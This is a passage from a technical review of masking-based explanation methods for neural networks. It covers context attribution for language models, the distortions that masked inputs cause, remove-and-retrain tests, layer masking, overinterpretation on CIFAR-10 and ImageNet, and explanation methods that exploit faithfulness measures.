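| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.87 | 1.8 |
| Occlusion | 0.17 | 192.1 | 0.24 | 32.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.68 | 455.9 | 0.82 | 152.2 |
| ContextCite, 500 masks | 0.72 | 410.7 | 0.83 | 179.5 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 403.7 | 0.89 | 144.2 |

Occlusion failed because the planted passages were redundant, like A and B. Redundancy probably hurt ContextCite too. If each of five interchangeable passages is visible half the time, any one of them matters only when the other four are hidden, which happens in a sixteenth of the masks.

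Showing the model one passage at a time matched TracLLM on the first test and came within two points of it on the second, in about a hundredth of the time. This method needs one evaluation per passage, as occlusion does, but each prompt is about 100 words long instead of thousands. TracLLM can combine several kinds of score, including this one, which may be why the results are so close.

Testing each passage alone works here because any planted passage is enough to produce the wrong answer. It fails when the answer needs two passages, such as one saying that Alice is taller than Bob and another saying that Bob is taller than Charlie. Wang and colleagues prove that TracLLM with Shapley values finds every relevant passage if the answer needs all of them or if any one is enough, provided that K is at least the number of relevant passages. The proof doesn't cover mixed cases, such as an answer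 that needs one passage together with either of two others.

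## What a chosen subset shows about the model

A subset that scores well can still give a false picture of the model. Masking may have lowered the score because the masked input was unlike the network's training data, rather than because it removed evidence. The subset may make no sense to a person, or the search may have exploited a flaw in the scoring measure. Even when the result is sound, other subsets are often equally good.

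### Drops caused by unfamiliar inputs

Most networks are not trained on masked inputs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the effect by replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, classified 76.7 per cent of the original photographs correctly but only 0.5 per cent of the masked ones. When they trained the same architecture from scratch on masked photographs, it reached 63.5 per cent. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the useful information, and most of the original drop occurred because the network had not been trained on masked images.

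Hase and colleagues point out that, for one particular trained network, replacing the features clearly caused the drop in score. But they argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what the network learned from its data. Suppose a network learns to judge the sentiment of single words. Hiding the word leaves only a mask token, which never appeared in training, so the network's score for it, against which every drop is measured, depends largely on arbitrary factors such as the random starting weights.

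They compared five ways of hiding words:

- **Attention mask:** the network ignores the hidden tokens when it processes the others.
- **Mask token:** a special token takes the place of each hidden one.
- **Deletion:** the hidden tokens disappear and the text becomes shorter.
- **Zero vector:** zeros replace the numbers that represent each hidden token.
- **Averaging over likely words:** a language model fills the gaps in different ways, and the method averages the predictions.

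Hase and colleagues hid a random 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens and measured accuracy. They used ten trained copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, language networks from 2018 and 2019, on two datasets. Every method hid the same tokens, so any difference in accuracy came from what replaced them.

The attention mask and the mask token did best, and the better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 5.5 points. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy was up to 10.5 points lower with zero vectors than with mask tokens. Averaging over likely words produces the most natural text, but it regularly scored more than 10 points below the best method, possibly because the new words add evidence, for example if the language model replaces "terrible" with "great".

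### Training on masked inputs

A more direct remedy is to train the model on masked inputs. Hase and colleagues added a masked copy of every text to each training batch, with the same label and only 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of its tokens visible. This raised accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points and lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. It also almost eliminated the differences between replacement methods.

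Explanations of the retrained networks often scored much worse. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the comprehensiveness of the sets found by random search fell from 55.8 to 31.6. On SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, their sufficiency rose from −1.5 to 15.4 (lower is better), though sufficiency changed little on the other datasets. Hase and colleagues explain that inputs unlike a network's training data can more easily push its confidence to zero or one, so part of the earlier scores came from the inputs being unfamiliar.

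The lower scores may also partly reflect a real change in what the network relies on. A network trained on texts with most of their words missing learns to use whatever evidence remains, so removing a few words should damage its predictions less. Either way, the explanations describe the retrained network, so they don't help someone who has to explain a network already in use.

Bassan and colleagues, in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, object that random masking leaves open which features to hide and how many, and may hide critical ones. If it hides "not" in "not good" and keeps the negative label, for example, the network learns from a misleading example. They instead train a network to choose its own sufficient subset. The network produces a prediction and marks some of its input features, and then processes the input again with the unmarked features masked. Training minimises

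prediction error + λ × (error on the masked input) + ξ × (size of the subset),

where the second term compares the prediction on the masked input with the original one, and λ and ξ set the balance between the three aims.

When mask tokens replaced the other tokens on SNLI, 95.9 per cent of these subsets preserved the prediction, compared with 49.3 per cent of those that backward selection found for an ordinary network. But they also contained more of the tokens, 39 per cent compared with 12.7 per cent. Accuracy fell by 0.3 points on SNLI and by 4.7 points in a separate test on ImageNet.

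In the same experiments, how often a subset preserved the prediction depended heavily on what replaced the other pixels. For handwritten digits, backward selection chose 2.4 per cent of the pixels on average. Those subsets preserved the prediction 98 per cent of the time when an attacker could change the other pixels slightly, but only 46 per cent of the time when zeros replaced them. Backward selection checks that each subset is sufficient under the replacement value used in the search, so the low figure suggests that the test used a different value.

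### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues used retraining to grade explanation methods, in a test they call ROAR (remove and retrain):

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the explanation method.
2. Replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent with the mean colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the modified training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the modified test images. A larger fall means a better ranking.

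The first test used artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and a ranking that put the 12 useless features first. Removing the useless features quickly lowered accuracy when the model wasn't retrained, so the ranking looked good. When the model was retrained, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 were gone.

On three sets of photographs, rankings from plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a modified gradient method) did worse than random rankings at every level of removal. Two methods that combine gradients from 15 noisy copies of the image did far better than random. Hooker and colleagues did not test a masking search. Testing one on ImageNet would require ranking the features of 1.28 million training images. If each image were divided into 50 regions, a greedy ranking would take 1,275 evaluations per image, or about 19 days for the whole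 set at 1,000 evaluations a second, before any retraining.

ROAR also tests a different network from the one the method explained. If A and B are interchangeable and the test removes A from every image, the new network learns to use B and accuracy stays the same, even if the original network relied on A. The test also scores a method over a whole dataset, so it can't check the explanation of a single prediction.

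*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) showed another bias in remove-and-retrain by randomly removing half of each image in a set of bird photographs. Retrained networks reached 71 per cent accuracy when the removed pixels were scattered, but only 28 per cent when they formed a single rectangle. Neither kind of removal used any information about a network, so the difference came from the shape of the hidden area.

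Explanation methods can benefit from the same effect. Song and colleagues blurred the importance maps from several methods, which makes the selected pixels clump together. Blurring uses neither the image nor the network, so it can't add information about the network. Yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 on ROAD, a variant designed to avoid some of ROAR's problems. A method that removes whole regions would probably have the same advantage over one that removes single pixels.

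### Hiding image regions inside the network

Retraining is unnecessary if the network can skip the hidden parts. Vision transformers make this fairly easy because they divide an image into patches and process each patch as a token. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) recommends dropping the tokens for the hidden patches. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives examples of masked images that transformers classify correctly with those tokens dropped, while ResNet-50 assigns the images to plausible but wrong categories.

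A convolutional network can't drop patches because it needs a complete grid of pixels. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, instead apply the mask again at every layer:

1. Fill the hidden area next to the visible part with averages of neighbouring visible values, so that the layer doesn't detect a false edge.
2. Run the layer.
3. Mark each output as visible if at least one of its inputs was visible.
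4. Set the other outputs to zero before the next layer.

When the network averages its results over the whole image near the end, it counts only the visible positions.

When small square patches of images were hidden from ResNet-50 in random order, its accuracy, averaged over all amounts of masking, was 18 per cent with black patches, 24 per cent with grey ones and 58 per cent with layer masking. The network often classified images with scattered black squares as mazes or crosswords, which they resemble. Hiding the most important patches first reduced accuracy less than hiding patches at random, because the important ones tend to lie together and form a less misleading pattern.

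The shape of the mask can also help the network, because a mask that exactly covers a pair of sunglasses still has the outline of sunglasses. Balasubramanian and Feizi compared object-shaped masks with the same masks cut into four pieces and moved to opposite corners of the image. Of the masking methods they tested, layer masking gave the lowest accuracy with the object-shaped masks and the highest with the cut-up ones, so the network relied on the outline least with that method. Training with grey patches made another ResNet-50 more tolerant of grey areas, but it still appeared to use the outline for some classes.

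Better masking also improved explanations. The researchers ran LIME with each masking method, then replaced its top 20 patches with grey. Accuracy fell further when LIME had used layer masking (to 33 per cent) than when it had used grey patches (to 61 per cent), even though the test itself used grey.

Some recent studies repeat their tests with several replacement values. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, uses black, white, the darkest value in each scan, and a transformer setting that blocks attention to the hidden patches. *MambaLIFT* (2026) compares explanation methods using a mean colour, then repeats the comparison with blurred pixels. Repeating a test can show when a conclusion depends on one replacement, but it doesn't make the masked inputs realistic.

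### When a realistic input contradicts the explanation

If an explanation must guarantee the prediction for every realistic text that contains it, a prediction can have no valid explanation. For example, the one-word review "great" is positive, but the negative review "not great" also contains that word, so even the whole first review doesn't guarantee a positive prediction.

Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* that an explanation method can meet this standard for every input if and only if no input is part of another with a different label. They found such pairs in nine of the ten datasets they checked, which covered molecules, proteins, peptides and text. In MUTAG, 14 per cent of the molecules were part of another molecule with a different label. In ENZYMES, a protein dataset, the share was only 2.2 per cent, but removing all the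 conflicts would have required relabelling 82 per cent of the dataset.

This limit doesn't apply to images of a fixed size, where no complete image is part of another. It also doesn't prevent a masking search from succeeding, because the search only tests whether the prediction stays the same when it masks the other features. The whole input always passes that test. But Weinbauer and colleagues show that on some tasks an explanation can pass it without providing any information about the classifier.

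### Subsets that people cannot recognise

In *Overinterpretation*, Carter and colleagues used backward selection on CIFAR-10, whose images belong to ten classes, such as birds and ships. For each image, they kept the 5 per cent of pixels that the search hid last, about 51 out of 1,024, and set the rest to the average colour. They tested three convolutional networks of types introduced between 2014 and 2016. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

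| Network | Full images | Selected 5% | Random 5% | Retrained on selected 5% | Retrained on random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 10.0 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 10.1 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 10.0 | 92.6 | 53.7 |

The first three columns of numbers are for networks trained on full images. These networks did no better than chance on random pixels, but on the selected pixels they were almost as accurate as on full images, and slightly more confident on average. The last two columns are for new networks trained and tested only on the reduced images.

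Four people then tried to classify 100 of the reduced images without seeing any training examples. Their average accuracy with the selected 5 per cent of pixels was 19.2 per cent, compared with about 94 per cent for people who saw full images in an earlier test. Accuracy rose steadily as the visible share increased to 30 and then 50 per cent.

Using their faster gradient-based search on ImageNet, Carter and colleagues found that the Inception v3 network needed an average of only 9 per cent of the pixels to reach 90 per cent confidence. The subset for a pizza lay mostly on the edge of the plate and the table, the one for a giant panda included bamboo, and the one for a traffic light consisted of sky.

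Carter and colleagues argue that an accurate explanation should look like nonsense if the network relies on nonsense, and that methods that favour sensible-looking explanations can mislead people about the network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* likewise defines faithfulness by what the model does, not by what a person would do with the same input.

### Whether the patterns are in the data

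There are more than 10^86 ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024, so a search might find sets that happen to trigger one network without containing any useful information. The transfer test seems to support this. When Carter and colleagues selected pixels with one ResNet18 network, that network classified 94.8 per cent of the reduced images correctly. A second ResNet18, trained on the same data from different starting weights, classified only 25.8 per cent correctly, and the other two types of network classified 29.2 and 27.5 per cent correctly.

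Carter and colleagues conclude instead that the patterns are real statistical signals in the dataset. New networks learned from the selected pixels almost as well as from full images, even when a different type of network had made the selection. On this view, the images contain many signals and each network learns to rely on some of them, so a network can fail on pixels selected for another network even though it could have learned to use them.

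The retraining result has another possible explanation. The search chose pixels to support the first network's prediction, so their positions may reveal that prediction, and a new network could learn to identify the class from the positions, much as a network can recognise sunglasses from the outline of a mask. Training on the positions alone, without the colours, would help to distinguish the two explanations. The positions of random pixels can't reveal the class, yet networks trained on random pixels still reached about 50 per cent accuracy, five times the rate of guessing. Scattered pixels therefore carry information about the class, but probably not enough to explain accuracy above 90 per cent.

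Correctly classified images had larger sufficient subsets than misclassified ones at every threshold. This is surprising because the networks were less confident about the misclassified images, so they should have needed more pixels to reach a given threshold. Carter and colleagues suggest that reliance on very small patterns may contribute to errors.

Two partial remedies made the subsets larger. One averages the outputs of several networks, which rely on different signals. The other hides a random 20 per cent of pixels during training and testing. For ResNet18, this lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 95.2 to 94.2 per cent but raised it from 75.1 to 80.4 per cent on images with added noise, blur and other damage. Training a network to resist adversarial attacks did not solve the problem.

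### Checks for overfitting to the measure

A search that maximises comprehensiveness and sufficiency will score well on them, so Zhou and Shah ran several checks to see whether their beam search found good explanations or merely exploited these two measures. They used the same RoBERTa network and short film-review sentences as before.

The first check used four other measures. Removing words in the order the search ranked them reversed the network's decision after 25.2 per cent of the words on average, less than for any other method (LIME came next with 28.1 per cent). Removing only the top word changed the decision in 25.0 per cent of cases, close to the 26.4 per cent for occlusion, which is the best possible method on that measure. The search came third on how well its ranking matches the effects of removing single words, a measure on which occlusion is also best by definition.

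On the fourth measure, a random ranking beat every method. This measure favors rankings for which the score rises steadily as words are put back in order from least to most important. But a good ranking puts words that count against the prediction at the bottom, so the score falls before it rises. Zhou and Shah therefore reject this measure.

They next added random noise to each word's rank. If the search had ranked a word highly because of its effect in one particular partial sentence, small changes in the order should destroy the search's advantage. At the highest noise level, two words four places apart swapped about 24 per cent of the time. The search's comprehensiveness fell slightly faster than that of the other methods but remained the highest. Human ratings of how positive or negative each word is also agreed better with the search's rankings than with those of any other method except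 LIME.

### Recovering planted evidence

All these measures except the human ratings depend on the network's response to masked text, so they could share the same weakness. Zhou and Shah therefore trained networks on data in which they already knew the evidence for the labels. They assigned random labels to the reviews, then planted evidence for both labels in some tests and for only one in others. The evidence could be the word "excellent", the sentence "This is a great movie!", or a consistent choice of "the" over "a".

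The table shows precision, the share of planted words among the top-ranked words, when the number of top-ranked words equals the number of planted ones:

| Planted evidence | Labels | Beam search | LIME | Shapley values | Occlusion | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | both | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| One word | one | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| A sentence | both | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
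| A sentence | one | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| Swapped words | both | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Swapped words | one | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

The search did best when a planted sentence marked only one label. Hiding that sentence turns the review into a valid example of the other label, so the score drops sharply. When both labels have planted sentences, hiding one leaves a review with no evidence for either label. The training data contained no such reviews, so the network's response to one need not identify all the planted words.

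Swapped words cause a similar problem. If "the" marks one label and "a" marks the other, hiding "the" doesn't turn it into "a". The search can measure the effect of removing a word, but not of replacing it with another. Zhou and Shah attribute the failures to this mismatch. Planted evidence can reveal such failures because the search isn't given the answer, but it only covers kinds of evidence that researchers know how to plant.

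### A method that exploits the insertion curve

Evidence of exploitation is stronger for images. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) built a method that directly maximises the area under the insertion curve. It uses gradients to adjust a mask in which each pixel can be partly visible, then converts the mask into an ordinary ranking for the test. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, its insertion area was 0.849, compared with 0.566 for the best established method.

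They then tested whether these high scores depended on the same internal features as the original prediction. They applied greedy deletion to the network's channels (each the output of one learned feature detector), repeatedly switching off the one that lowered the class probability most, until that probability had halved. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels off. The new method kept 82 per cent of its insertion area, while the established methods in the comparison kept 38 to 46 per cent. The new method's rankings therefore produced the right class largely through parts of the network that the original prediction had not relied on.

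A second test started from a black image. The unrestricted method could make the six networks tested predict a requested class 93 to 100 per cent of the time. The image contained no evidence for any class, so the pattern that led to these predictions must have come from the mask.

Measuring deletion as well would not have exposed the problem. The new method had the worst deletion area on ImageNet (0.207 for ResNet-50), but its insertion area minus its deletion area was still 0.64, compared with 0.42 for the best established method. Zhou and Shah's search maximises the same kind of difference.

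Zhang and McMillan's remedy blocks any gradient update that would move the network's internal values further from those for the original image. Its strictest version reduced success on black images to 0.1 per cent and cut the share of insertion area that remained with the channels switched off to 42 per cent. The insertion area fell to 0.590, still higher than for the established methods. The internal test is limited because switching channels off creates unnatural states inside the network. A similar test on a vision transformer also did not clearly separate the exploiting method from two others.

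Zhang and McMillan did not test greedy search. A greedy search over 50 regions can form far fewer patterns than a method that adjusts every pixel, so it probably can't exploit the curve in this way as easily. A greedy search over single pixels can form more patterns, and the *Overinterpretation* results show that it can find ones people don't recognise.

### Several explanations for one prediction

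Even without any of these problems, a search may return only one of many valid answers. With a threshold of 0.8 in the four-edge graph, A and C form a smallest sufficient subset, and so do B and C. If a network needs any five of ten equally useful words, there are 252 smallest sufficient subsets. Which one a search returns depends on how it breaks ties.

Subset-minimal sets, which contain no smaller sufficient subset, can also differ in size, as *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) illustrates for one prediction of a network. In the human test on CIFAR-10, people found the smallest sets of pixels the hardest to recognise, which is a reason for caution about assuming that smaller explanations are more meaningful. Bassan and colleagues note in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that researchers commonly make this assumption.

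Carter and colleagues also found that ordinary backward selection and the gradient-based version returned different sufficient subsets for the same CIFAR-10 networks. For ResNet20, the selected pixels gathered along the bottom edge of the images, and the researchers traced this to how the search broke ties. Although all the subsets were sufficient, a map of the selected pixels can reflect the search as much as the network.

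Repeating the search on the features not yet chosen finds some of the other sufficient subsets, but only ones that don't overlap. A simpler calculation finds the features that every sufficient subset shares, provided that adding a feature never lowers the score. It hides each feature alone and picks out those whose absence takes the score below the threshold. If the score stays above the threshold, the other features form a sufficient subset without the hidden one. If it falls below, no smaller set without that feature can score higher, so every sufficient subset must include it.

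Hiding one feature at a time, as in occlusion, can identify indispensable features, those that every sufficient subset must contain. In the four-edge graph with a threshold of 0.8, hiding C lowers the score to 0.75, while hiding any other edge leaves it at 0.85 or more. So C is indispensable, while A and B can replace each other. This method fails if adding features can lower the score. In "a fine film, not bad", hiding "not" takes the score below the threshold, yet "fine" is sufficient without it.
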